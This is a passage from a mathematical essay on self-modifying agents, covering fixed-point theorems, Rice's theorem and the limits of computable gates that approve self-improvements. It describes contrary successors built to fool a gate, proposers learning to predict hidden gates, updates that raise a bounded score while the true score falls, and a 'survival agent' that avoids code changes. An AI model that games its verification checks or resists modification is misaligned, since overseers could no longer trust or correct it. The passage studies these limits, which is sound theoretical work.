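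Under this encoding, some policies have no name, and we can construct one. For each name $n$, let $h_n$ be a history of one step in which the agent selected $n$. Let $\delta$ be a policy that on each $h_n$ gives the opposite of the answer that $\iota(n)$ gives there. If $\delta$ had a name $d$, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer on $h_d$, which is impossible. So $\delta$ is a policy that the agent cannot select. When a model of this kind allows "any self-modification", it therefore allows only those that have a name.

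A program used to name a policy may run forever on some histories, but a policy must always act. Orseau and Ring limit computation steps and memory, and substitute default outputs if a program exceeds the limits. Every program short enough to fit then has a definite policy.

### Scott's domains

The other repair keeps policies as inputs and restricts the maps. A *domain* is a set ordered by information, so that $x \le y$ means that $y$ contains everything in $x$ and perhaps more. It has a least member $\bot$, which stands for no information, and every increasing sequence has a limit. A map between domains is *continuous* if it preserves these limits and the order, so adding information to the input never removes information from the output.

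In 1969 Dana Scott constructed a domain $D$ with more than one member that is isomorphic to the domain of continuous maps from $D$ to itself, so each member corresponds to exactly one such map and each map to exactly one member. A domain with this property is *reflexive*. The example with sets of whole numbers is slightly weaker, because several sets of instructions may encode the same map.

Scott's construction builds $D$ in stages. Let $D_0$ have two members, $\bot$ and $\top$, with $\bot < \top$, and let $D_{n+1}$ contain the continuous maps from $D_n$ to itself. Then $D_1$ has three members, the two constant maps and the identity. The fourth function, which swaps $\bot$ and $\top$, is excluded because it reverses the order. $D_2$ has ten members. If all functions were allowed, $D_1$ would have 4 members and $D_2$ would have 256. Each stage fits inside the next, starting with the members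 of $D_0$ as constant maps, and each member of $D_{n+1}$ has an approximation in $D_n$. A member of $D$ is an infinite sequence with one entry from each stage, where each entry is the approximation of the next. Because the maps are continuous, these approximations are enough to determine a whole map.

The same method solves the policy equation with policies as inputs if we allow only continuous maps and add "no answer" to the actions, ordered below both yes and no. The flip map is then continuous, and "no answer" is its fixed point. $P$ also contains a contrary agent $c$, which receives a policy $q$, works out what $q$ answers when given $q$, and gives the opposite. When $c$ receives itself, its answer must equal its own opposite, so it gives no answer.

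Although it would be useful, no agent in this space can answer "yes" whenever another agent gives no answer and "no" whenever the other does answer. It would have to withdraw its "yes" if the other agent's output went from "no answer" to "yes". Domains give every admitted policy a code, but some of those policies never answer. Using names and default outputs instead guarantees that every named policy always answers, though it leaves some policies without names.

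### Replacing self-modification by memory

Self-modification may seem to let a program do things that an ordinary program cannot. As long as the interpreter is a fixed program, this is false. Let $U$ be an interpreter that takes a code $c$ and an observation $o$ and returns an action and the next code, and let the self-modifying agent start with code $c_0$. The following program $N$ never changes its own text:

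1. Store $c_0$ in a variable $c$.
2. When an observation $o$ arrives, run $U$ on $c$ and $o$.
3. Output the action, store the new code in $c$, and return to step 2.

At the first observation, both agents run $c_0$. If they hold the same code at one step and receive the same observation, they output the same action and hold the same code at the next step. By induction, they agree at every step, and if one runs forever on some observation, so does the other. When the self-modifying program changes its code, $N$ changes its memory instead.

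This is also why people can disagree about whether an agent modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, involves no policy modification in their model. The program's preferred action in a given situation changes as it learns, but one fixed function from histories to actions describes the whole process.

Because of the equivalence, a self-modifying program on a programmable interpreter cannot produce a pattern of answers that no ordinary program can produce. For example, a program cannot rewrite itself into the kind of perfect predictor that the flipped diagonal rules out. The equivalence also means that a theorem about self-modification cannot rule out input-output behaviour that an ordinary program already has.

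A self-modification may make the agent a thousand times faster without changing any of its answers. $N$ gives the same answers but needs extra time to simulate $U$ and memory for the code it stores.

The agent also learns nothing about its own future from the equivalence. The text of $N$ never changes, but its later actions depend on codes that do not exist yet. An agent that must be sure of a new code before adopting it has to find the same proof whether it stores the code in a file or a variable. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, contrast two frameworks on this point. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent for acting in unknown computable environments, assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility. An agent in Orseau and Ring's framework would have to convince itself that its future versions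 behave well, as it would with any other part of the environment.

The proof assumes that the agent cannot change the interpreter $U$. If it can, we can include $U$ in the agent state and repeat the proof with whatever runs $U$, such as the processor, in its place. This works as long as the state includes everything the agent can alter.

Finally, both agents must receive the same observations. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes does not depend on its self-modifications. An environment that can read the agent's text may violate this assumption. Orseau and Ring observe that for each agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. If such an environment identifies agents by their text, it can treat $N$ and the self-modifying program differently, even though they would give the same answers to the same questions.

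### Where the agent ends

An encoding must list what belongs to the agent state, so it needs a boundary between the agent and its environment. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this boundary is clear for someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, but that an agent embedded in its environment has no such well-defined channels. The environment may even contain a copy of the agent that runs the same code on the same experiences. Depending on where we draw the boundary, the agent controls either only its own action or the actions of both copies.

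Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, moved the agent's code into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run on an external device with unlimited speed. Their "survival agent" has utility 1 while its code equals the original and 0 otherwise, so even editing a comment in the code reduces its utility to 0.

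The definition also affects how the agent explores. In one example, an environment deletes the agent's code for one step if the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. Ring and Orseau argue that once the survival agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If the danger later disappears, the agent will not find out. An agent with a looser test of identity, such as one that counts a restored copy as an uninterrupted life, would not have this reason to avoid the action.

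*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* also removes the external device, so the environment computes the agent. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed local rule. The designer chooses the initial state of a small square of cells, and the agent scores a point for every step on which a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. The pattern may drift out of the original square, so only the initial program is clearly the agent. Its later states are a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function evaluates, possibly all of it. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is the agent, but they can still define the best initial program because they score each candidate from outside, by what follows from it.

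### When the agent can change its own identity test

If an agent's identity depends on a test, a sufficiently thorough self-modification may change the test too. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) studies this case with three linear operators on a space of system states. $U$ updates the system, $D$ distinguishes its features, and $R$ produces its description of itself. Two operators *commute* if the order in which they are applied makes no difference, which for $U$ and $D$ means $UD - DU = 0$.

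Perrier assumes that $R$ is built by sums and products from $D$ and operators that commute with $U$. Then $UR - RU$ is a sum of terms that each contain $UD - DU$. So if an update interferes with the tests, describing the system and then updating the description gives a different result from updating the system and then describing it, unless the terms cancel or vanish.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't establish the conclusion Perrier draws from it. He calls a system's identity unconditional if all three operators preserve some non-trivial property of its states. He concludes that no such property exists in a system that modifies its own tests, so identity depends on what an outside observer chooses to hold fixed. But he derives only that a preserved property must also be compatible with $UD - DU$, which narrows the candidates without eliminating them.

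A version of the yes-or-no agent is a counterexample. It has two bits, one for whether it reverses its answers and one for whether its identity test checks for reversed answers. Each update $U$ flips both bits. Let $D$ and $R$ both be the operator that keeps the state 00 and sends the other three states to zero. Starting from 00, applying $D$ and then $U$ gives 11, but applying $U$ and then $D$ gives zero, so $D$ and $U$ do not commute. All three operators still preserve the property that the two bits are equal. By Perrier's definition, this agent has an unconditional identity, although every update changes both bits.

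The example also supports his underlying concern. Each update preserves the property that the agent passes its current test, so the agent still passes after its answers have reversed. An observer with a copy of the original test that the agent cannot access would notice the reversal after one update. Perrier mentions that ordinary software also gets its continuity from outside, through source control and cryptographic attestation.

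Whether a test is outside the agent again depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Perrier lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps versions according to their benchmark scores, among the systems whose test is fixed, but later cites it as a system that can modify its tests. Both descriptions can be right only if the agent state includes different things in each. His comparison of such systems to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", is also looser than he suggests. In his formalism, the liar paradox arises when two operators commute, whereas his theorem about self-modification concerns operators that do not.

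### Signs of a wrong encoding

A complete agent state, together with the next observation, determines the next action and the next state, or at least their probabilities. If the state omits something that a modification can change, the agent can behave differently in the same recorded state. Suppose an engineer records only the contents of the agent's program file, and an update replaces the interpreter with one that prints every answer reversed. The agent's answers change even though the file stays the same.

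An encoding can also distinguish too much. If any difference in program text counts as a different agent, an update that only adds a comment produces a new agent each time, so no state is ever stable even though the agents all give identical answers. Comparing agents by behaviour avoids this problem but can distinguish too little. Two programs with the same policy may differ in speed, in how an environment that reads their text responds to them, and in what a rewrite turns them into. If a modification gives different results for two programs that the encoding treats as one state, it isn't a well-defined map on those states, and no fixed-point theorem about such maps applies.

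If a model is said to allow more self-modifications than it does, the error is harder to detect, since nothing in the model's behaviour looks wrong. To check for it, we first ask whether policies can appear in the agent's inputs or memory. If they can, and the agent is also supposed to be able to adopt every policy, we can look for a policy that has no name by reversing the answer each named policy gives when it is given its own name.

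A model may also leave out the outcome in which a program never answers, as happens when its encoding has only the values yes and no. Kleene's recursion theorem gives such a program when applied to the modification that swaps yes and no answers. The program computes the same function before and after the swap, which is possible only if it never answers.

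## Agents as programs: the recursion theorem and what an automatic gate can decide

Kleene's recursion theorem applies to every rewrite that a program can carry out. If $f$ is a total computable function from indices to indices, some program $e$ computes the same function as its rewrite $f(e)$. According to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010), Kleene stated and proved the result in two lines of a short 1938 note.

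The proof relies on two facts about programs. There is a universal program, which takes an index and an input and runs the program with that index on that input. There is also a mechanical way to write an input into a program's text. Suppose a program takes a number $n$ and a question, and answers yes if the question has more than $n$ letters. Adding the line "let $n = 5$" to its text gives a program that takes only the question. By Kleene's *s-m-n theorem*, a total computable function makes this edit for any program and input. It never runs the program it edits, so it halts even if the edited program would run forever.

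Higuchi gives the proof in this form:

1. For each number $x$, let $q(x)$ be the index of the program "on input $z$, run program $x$ on input $x$; if it halts with output $v$, run program $v$ on $z$". By the s-m-n theorem, $q$ is total and computable, because it only writes $x$ into a fixed text.
2. The function that maps $x$ to $f(q(x))$ is also total and computable. Let $b$ be an index for it.
3. Let $e = q(b)$.
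4. On any input $z$, program $e$ first runs program $b$ on input $b$. This halts with output $f(q(b))$, which is $f(e)$. Program $e$ then runs program $f(e)$ on $z$, so $\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$.

As in Lawvere's proof, a program runs on its own code, and the modified diagonal takes its own code $b$ as input. This code exists because every computable function has an index. Partial functions are essential here because program $q(x)$ runs forever whenever program $x$ doesn't halt on $x$.

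The proof of the recursion theorem is so short that it can look like a trick. Kleene first found the theorem in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which it arises naturally, and then translated it into computability theory (Terwijn 2024, *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory*).

### Why no improver improves every program

An improver is a total computable function $f$ meant to replace each program with a better one. If "better" depends only on what a program does, the improver fails on at least one program, because the recursion theorem gives a program $e$ that does the same thing as $f(e)$. *Fixed point theorems for precomplete numberings* (2018) notes that a program can compute $e$ from a code of $f$, so anyone who has the improver's text can construct a program it doesn't improve.

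This limit still allows a rewrite to improve every program that always halts. Let $f(e)$ be the program "run program $e$ and add 1 to its output", and let higher outputs be better. Applying $f$ repeatedly turns the program that always outputs 5 into one that always outputs 6, then 7, and so on without end. Kleene's theorem guarantees that $f$ has a fixed point, which must satisfy $\varphi_e(x) = \varphi_e(x) + 1$ on every input $x$ where it halts. No number equals itself plus 1, so a fixed point halts on no input. The flip map likewise changes every program that answers at least one question.

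At the other extreme, let $f$ replace every program with the best one, if one exists. Its fixed points are the programs that already behave like the best one, so it is no defect that $f$ fails to improve them. Kleene's theorem does not distinguish such a fixed point from one that never halts.

If the program $f(e)$ halts on every input for every $e$, even when program $e$ does not, then the fixed point also halts on every input, because it computes the same function as its replacement. Such an improver therefore fails on some program that always halts. "Add 1" avoids this because its replacement runs forever whenever the original does.

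Kleene's theorem doesn't rule out improvements that keep a program's behaviour the same. For any given program, the theorem leaves open whether an improver can return a version that gives the same answers in half the time.

### How a program obtains its own text

In Moschovakis's version of the theorem, for any computable function $h$ of two inputs, there is a program $z$ with
$$\varphi_z(x) = h(z, x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$
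To derive this from the version above, let $f(e)$ be the index of the program that computes $h(e, x)$ on input $x$. The s-m-n theorem makes $f$ computable, and its fixed point is $z$. A programmer can therefore include the instruction "let $z$ be my own index" in any program.

With $h(e, x) = e$, the program prints its own index. A program that prints its own text is called a *quine*. This one in Python has 31 characters:

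`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The variable `s` holds a template with a gap, marked `%r`. The last instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is the whole line. The program doesn't open the file that contains it.

A program can have a complete description of itself without storing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. A quine does this by storing only part of its text and computing the whole text when needed. It uses the stored part both as instructions and as data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out the same structure in von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which consists of a constructor and a tape that describes it.

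Moschovakis uses Kleene's theorem to construct a self-reproducing Turing machine. A machine may leave stray marks on its tape beside its output, so he uses a computable function, *tidy*, that converts any machine into one that computes the same function and erases everything except the output. Kleene's theorem gives a machine $z$ that outputs the text of tidy($z$). Since tidy($z$) has the same output as $z$, it prints exactly its own text.

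Self-description also costs little length. In the proof of Kleene's theorem, the fixed point $q(b)$ is a fixed wrapper around the single number $b$, so its text is longer than the text of $f$ by only a constant amount. The same is true in Python:

`s="me='s=%r;exec(s)'%s;print(me)";exec(s)`

This program stores its instructions in `s` and then executes them. The first instruction reconstructs the program's full text and stores it in `me`, and the second prints it. We can replace `print(me)` with a million characters of other instructions that use `me`. The overhead remains 32 characters, plus a few for any quotation marks and line breaks that need escaping.

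Zhang and colleagues propose that a system can sustain its own improvement only above a threshold of self-access, and they suggest that the minimum length of a self-reproducing machine may measure von Neumann's original threshold. By that measure the threshold is very low for Python programs, although they rely on the Python interpreter for most of what they do. A program can easily obtain its own full text, but deciding whether a change to that text is an improvement is much harder. Zhang and colleagues list the undecidability of that question among their results.

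### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Rice showed how general this difficulty is. A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on what a program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By *Rice's theorem*, no program that always halts can decide a non-trivial extensional property correctly for every program.

Kleene's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a program $D$ decides such a property. Choose a program $a$ that has the property and a program $b$ that lacks it. Let $f(e) = b$ if $D$ classifies $e$ as having the property, and $f(e) = a$ otherwise. This $f$ is total and computable, so by the theorem some program $e$ computes the same function as $f(e)$. If $D$ classifies $e$ as having the property, $e$ behaves like $b$ and lacks it. Otherwise, $e$ behaves like $a$ and has it, so $D$ misclassifies $e$ in both cases.

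Higuchi's example is the property of outputting 0 on every input. To test whether program $e$ halts on input $x$, we could write the program "ignore the input, run $e$ on $x$, then output 0". This new program outputs 0 on every input exactly when $e$ halts on $x$, so a decision procedure for the property would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a given character.

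### What a gate can guarantee

A *gate* is a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask what such a procedure can guarantee. In their model, the current agent and its proposed successor are program indices $p$ and $q$. A score $J$ assigns each agent a value in an ordered set, and $q$ is a strict improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$. The score represents what the designer wants, so it need not be computable. The gate is a total computable function $V$, where $V(p, q)$ is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only strict improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

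Their first theorem shows that no gate is both sound and complete for a very simple score. Let $J(p) = 1$ if agent $p$ outputs 1 on input 0, and $J(p) = 0$ if it outputs anything else or runs forever. For the yes-or-no agent, this is a test with one question, and the right answer is yes.

To prove this, let $p$ be an agent that answers no to the test question, so $J(p) = 0$. By the recursion theorem, there is an agent $q$ that computes $V(p, q)$, then answers no if the result is 1 and yes if it is 0. Since $V$ always halts, so does $q$.

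- If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ answers no and $J(q) = 0$. The gate has accepted an agent that is no better than $p$, so it isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ answers yes and $J(q) = 1$. The gate has rejected a strict improvement, so it isn't complete.

The agent $q$ applies the flip map to the gate's verdict. The same construction defeated the perfect predictor, but the agent there received its own text as a question, whereas $q$ obtains its text through the recursion theorem.

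Moser and colleagues also point out that the proof requires the score $J$ to be extensional, meaning that it depends only on the function the agent computes, and some behaviour to score strictly higher than another. If every agent has the same score, a gate that rejects everything is sound and complete. If the score rewards short program texts, a gate can decide by counting characters. The theorem covers expected reward in an environment or a success rate over a set of tasks, as long as the score is extensional.

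Every gate misclassifies infinitely many successors of this $p$, so no finite list of corrections can repair a gate. If a gate misclassified only finitely many, a new gate could store the correct answers for those in a table and use the old rule for the rest. The new gate would then correctly decide, for every $q$, whether it improves on $p$, which is impossible by the same proof.

When $p$ is fixed, being an improvement over $p$ is a non-trivial extensional property of $q$, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their first theorem close to Rice's. They describe their tools as classical. They go beyond the statement of Rice's theorem by constructing an explicit successor that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. The same construction works for a task that Rice's theorem does not cover.

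### Searching for one improvement

It may be enough for a designer to find one improvement whenever the available proposals include one, without judging every possible successor. Moser and colleagues model the source of proposals as a program $E_e$ with index $e$, where $E_e(p, i)$ is the $i$th proposed successor of $p$. A *searcher* $S$ receives $p$ and $e$, so it has the source's full code. It must always halt and return either one of the proposals or "none found". It is sound if every successor it returns is a strict improvement, and *weakly complete* if it returns some proposal whenever at least one proposal is an improvement.

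No searcher is sound and weakly complete for every source. Let $p$ again answer no. The recursion theorem gives a source $E_e$ whose first proposal is an agent $q$ and whose later proposals are all $p$. The agent $q$ computes $S(p, e)$, then answers no if the result is $q$ and yes otherwise.

If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ answers no and isn't an improvement, so the searcher isn't sound. If it doesn't return $q$, then $q$ answers yes and is the only improvement on the list. Weak completeness then requires the searcher to return some proposal, but the only other choice is $p$, which isn't an improvement over itself. So a searcher can fail even when it has the source's code and the list contains only two different agents.

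### Random, hidden and changing gates

Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. Suppose a gate halts for every sequence of tosses, accepts each strict improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. For a given $p$ and $q$, the possible sequences form a binary tree with no infinite branch, so by König's lemma the tree is finite. A deterministic program can therefore follow every branch, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out. Moser and colleagues note that by a 1956 result of de Leeuw and others, the same holds for gates that merely halt with probability 1.

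The error bounds matter because a gate that accepts everything with probability 1/2, the fixed point of the flip map, leads to no contradiction, even though its verdicts carry no information.

Keeping the gate secret prevents a proposer from writing $q$, since $q$ contains the gate's code. But $q$ still exists, so the gate isn't sound and complete for all pairs of agents. A weaker guarantee, covering only the proposals from one particular source, may hold if that source has no information about the gate. Moser and colleagues warn that such isolation is hard to maintain, because a proposer can learn to predict a gate from its past verdicts. A gate that changes its internal state after each verdict also fails, because in any given state it is an ordinary gate, and the first theorem gives a successor that it misjudges in that state.

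Moser and colleagues extend the first theorem to pipelines in which separate programs propose, review and install updates, since a single program can simulate the whole pipeline. The extension requires that replacing the proposer alone can change the pipeline's score from 0 to 1. The theorems concern only computable gates, so a gate that consults a person is outside the model. All of the results are worst-case. Moser and colleagues stress that these results don't rule out self-improvement or show that gates are useless in restricted settings.

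### Budgets restore the guarantee for a different score

The guarantees return if scoring has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite. Let $J_T(p) = 1$ if agent $p$ outputs 1 on input 0 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher first runs $p$ on input 0 for $T$ steps to obtain its score. It then generates up to $B$ proposals in turn, spending at most $T_E$ steps on each and skipping any that isn't finished by then. It scores each generated proposal the same way and returns the first that scores higher than $p$, or "none found" if none does. This procedure always halts and is sound for $J_T$. If all $B$ proposals are generated within $T_E$ steps each, it is also weakly complete.

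The earlier proofs do not apply, because $J_T$ isn't extensional. Two agents with the same answers have different scores if only one of them meets the deadline. The contrary agent $q$ fails because it would have to run the whole search within its own $T$ steps. The budgets may depend on the agent and the source, provided the searcher can compute them before it begins.

Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that interact with an environment. They assume finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on computation in each round, and rational probabilities and rewards given by computable functions. The searcher can then calculate each agent's expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. If the rewards are arbitrary computable real numbers, it can approximate the expected rewards to any precision, but it can't always decide which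 of two is larger. A gate can still be sound if it accepts only when the approximations differ by at least some fixed amount.

These guarantees concern the bounded score, and a series of accepted updates can raise it while the true score falls. Suppose there are $n = 2k$ tasks. The true score counts the tasks that an agent eventually answers correctly, and the bounded score counts only correct answers within $T$ steps. Agent $p_i$ answers the first $i$ tasks correctly at once and gets the last $i$ wrong. It answers the tasks in between correctly, but only after more than $T$ steps. For $k = 3$, with tasks numbered 0 to 5, the agents perform as follows.

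| agent | correct in time | correct but late | wrong | bounded score | true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts every step from $p_0$ to $p_3$. For any $k$, the same construction raises the bounded score from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. None of these agents refers to itself or to the gate, so blocking the diagonal argument does not solve this problem.

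A single update can do more damage. If the proposer offers to replace $p_0$ with an agent that answers task 0 correctly in time and gets the other five wrong, the gate accepts, and the true score falls from 6 to 1. But the true score can't fall below the bounded score, since every correct answer within the deadline counts towards both. A gate that also required a bounded score of at least 5 would therefore guarantee a true score of at least 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would show that $p_0$ answers all six tasks correctly. How fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of these checks is an open problem.

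### Does one obstruction block all verification?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a single obstruction prevents any algorithm from certifying that a general, self-modifying AI is safe and will remain so. He argues that the obstruction reappears if one AI supervises another, or if the certificate rests on a finite set of tests.

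His central theorem is about a safety property $P$ of computable functions and a self-modification $f$, a total computable function on indices. It has three further hypotheses:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their replacements.
- A program that never halts on any input lacks $P$, and so does its replacement.
- Some program has $P$ but its replacement doesn't.

Under these hypotheses, no algorithm decides for every program whether $f$ preserves the program's status with respect to $P$. The proof is correct. Preservation of status under $f$ is an extensional property, and the last two hypotheses make it non-trivial, so Rice's theorem applies.

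Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can determine whether the replacement of a program known to have $P$ will also have it, but his own example contradicts this. In that example, $P$ is halting on every input, and $f$ keeps a program's answer on input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs. If the current program halts on every input, its replacement doesn't, so an algorithm that always prints "the property will be lost" is right about every program known to have $P$.

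The inference does hold for some other modifications. Let $P$ be the property of answering yes to question 0, and let the replacement answer question 0 as the current program answers question 1. Knowing the current program's answer to question 0 then doesn't help decide whether the replacement has $P$, because no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it answers yes to question 1. The conclusion depends on the particular modification, so it can't follow from generality or self-modification alone.

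He also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The rewrite "run program $e$ and add 1" casts doubt on this, because it preserves halting on every input forever while the program's outputs keep increasing. But it never destroys that property, so it does not satisfy the last hypothesis. A small change gives a rewrite that satisfies all the hypotheses: "run program $e$ on input 0; if the output is 0, run forever; otherwise run $e$ on the actual input and add 1". The program that always outputs 0 halts on every input, but its replacement never halts.

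The central theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether this rewrite preserves the program's status. But suppose we start from the program that always outputs 1. Its first successor always outputs 2, the next always outputs 3, and so on. A one-line induction proves that all of these programs halt on every input, even though each rewrite changes the output.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm is right about every program. The mistake is to conclude that no algorithm is right about a particular program. Most people can verify at a glance that the program "print yes, whatever the question" always answers yes, although no algorithm can decide that property for all programs. The other theorems that Gumbau Mezquita cites have the same limitation. Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in a given theory, but the safety of a particular program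 need not be among them. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no algorithm lists exactly those sentences of first-order logic that hold in all finite structures, but many individual sentences can still be proved to hold in all of them.

His argument against finite tests is sound for a verifier that only observes answers, because a program can be safe on the finitely many questions tested and unsafe on the rest. He extends the argument to every verifier that halts, on the grounds that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs one by one. But a verifier can also read the program's text. If the text is "print yes, whatever the question", the verifier can determine the answers to infinitely many questions at once.

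The argument about supervision assumes that every supervisor modifies itself by a rule that satisfies the three hypotheses, so it does not cover a fixed supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can verify a single finite system, and that his theorem may not apply when a designer restricts the permitted modifications. This leaves a collection of separate theorems, and one has to check the hypotheses of each for the system in question.

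The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) supports this caution. It lists more than forty impossibility results and claims, and Brcic and Yampolskiy report that some are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. The survey marks Rice's theorem as proven, but a result on the uncontrollability of AI as less than rigorous and limited to "degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy also conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Rice's theorem supports that conclusion only if the guarantee has to come from one procedure that works for all programs.

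### Restricted languages and updates with proofs

A designer can avoid the general problem by limiting which updates are possible. Suppose the yes-or-no agent's file may contain only a finite list of questions, with the fixed rule "answer yes to these and no to all others". A gate that checks whether the test question is on the list is then sound and complete for the score $J$. The contrary agent $q$ can't be written in this language, because it has to run the gate and a list of questions can't do that.

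Richer languages can keep this advantage if their effect on the score remains decidable, but this restriction limits what they can express. If every program in a language always answers yes or no, and one program that always halts can interpret the whole language, then the flipped diagonal is a computable yes-or-no rule that no program in the language computes. This matters only if the agent needs a rule that the language lacks.

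The other approach keeps the full programming language and requires each update to come with a proof. The gate only checks the proof it receives and doesn't search for one, so it always halts. It accepts $q$ only if the proof establishes that $J(q) > J(p)$. Moser and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as the standard design of this kind. Such a gate is sound if its proof system is, but they show that it is incomplete and misses infinitely many true improvements.

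For the score $J$, an improvement can lack a checkable proof only when the current agent $p$ runs forever on the test question. If $q$ answers yes to the question, the number of steps it takes is a sufficient proof, because the gate can run $q$ for that long and see. If $p$ answers no, its number of steps proves that $J(p) = 0$ in the same way, so every improvement over such an agent has a proof that the gate can check. If $p$ runs forever, $J(p) = 0$ as well, but no finite run of $p$ shows this, and no sound proof system proves it for every such $p$.

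A contrary agent can't exploit a sound gate of this kind. Suppose that $q$, when given the test question, searches for a proof of its own improvement that the gate would accept, and answers no if it finds one. If such a proof existed, $q$ would find it and answer no, but the proof would establish that $q$ answers yes. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. The search never ends, $q$ gives no answer, and the gate correctly doesn't accept it. As with the flip map on partial functions, there is no contradiction because $q$ can fail to answer.

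The gate misses more correct programs when the score is more demanding. If $J(q) = 1$ requires $q$ to answer every question correctly, no finite run of $q$ can establish this, so the proof has to be a general argument about the program's text. Some correct programs will then have no proof in the gate's proof system. The gate's soundness also depends on that system, since the gate can admit a harmful update if the system proves a false statement about $q$. If the agent may also replace the gate, it needs a reason to trust the new gate's proof system.

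## Agents that act on proofs: Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

To approve its own replacement, a proof-checking gate needs grounds for accepting that the new gate's theory proves only true statements. Löb's theorem limits which such statements a theory can prove. The proof of the theorem uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence that refers to its own provability.

### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's sentence

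Let $T$ be a theory that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$" and $\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner$ for the code number of $\varphi$. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula $\alpha(x)$ with one free variable there is a sentence $G$ such that
$$T \vdash G \leftrightarrow \alpha(\ulcorner G \urcorner).$$

1. Let $s$ be the function that takes the code of a formula $\beta(x)$ and returns the code of the sentence $\beta(\ulcorner \beta \urcorner)$, in which the formula applies to its own code. This is only a text edit, so $s$ is computable, and $T$ can prove what each of its values is.
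2. Given $\alpha$, let $\beta(x)$ be the formula "$\alpha$ holds of $s(x)$".
3. Let $G$ be the sentence $\beta(\ulcorner \beta \urcorner)$. By line 2, $G$ is equivalent to "$\alpha$ holds of $s(\ulcorner \beta \urcorner)$". By line 1, $s(\ulcorner \beta \urcorner)$ is the code of $G$.

For instance, if $\alpha$ is "has an even number of letters", $G$ is true exactly when $G$ has an even number of letters, and $T$ can prove or refute $G$ by counting them. The proof follows the same steps as Lawvere's. The values are sentences, and two sentences count as equal if $T$ proves them equivalent.

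On these values, the flip map sends $\varphi$ to "not $\varphi$". It has no fixed point if $T$ is consistent, because a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own negation yields a contradiction. The lemma doesn't provide such a sentence, since by Tarski's theorem no formula of $T$ expresses truth. But a formula can express provability. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the sentence "$\varphi$ has a proof in $T$". The map that sends $\varphi$ to "not $\Box\varphi$" does have a fixed point, which is Gödel's sentence:
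$$T \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\Box G.$$

Suppose the small agent answers yes to a sentence when it finds a proof in $T$, and no when it finds a proof of the negation. Then $G$ is true exactly when the agent never answers yes to $G$. If the agent did answer yes, $T$ would prove $G$. $T$ would also prove $\Box G$, because checking a proof is a calculation, and would therefore prove "not $G$". So if $T$ is consistent, the agent never answers yes, and $G$ is true. If $T$ proves only true sentences, the agent never answers no either. It gives no answer, which is again the outcome the flip map leaves unchanged.

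### Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about $\Box$, known as the provability conditions:

- If $T \vdash \varphi$, then $T \vdash \Box\varphi$. Anything that $T$ proves, it also proves to be provable.
- $T \vdash \Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$. Joining a proof of $\varphi \to \psi$ to a proof of $\varphi$ gives a proof of $\psi$.
- $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$. This is the first condition stated inside $T$.

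Löb's theorem states that if $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T \vdash \varphi$. The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the property "if $x$ is provable, then $\varphi$".

1. $T \vdash \psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, by the diagonal lemma.
2. $T \vdash \Box(\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi))$, from line 1 and the first condition.
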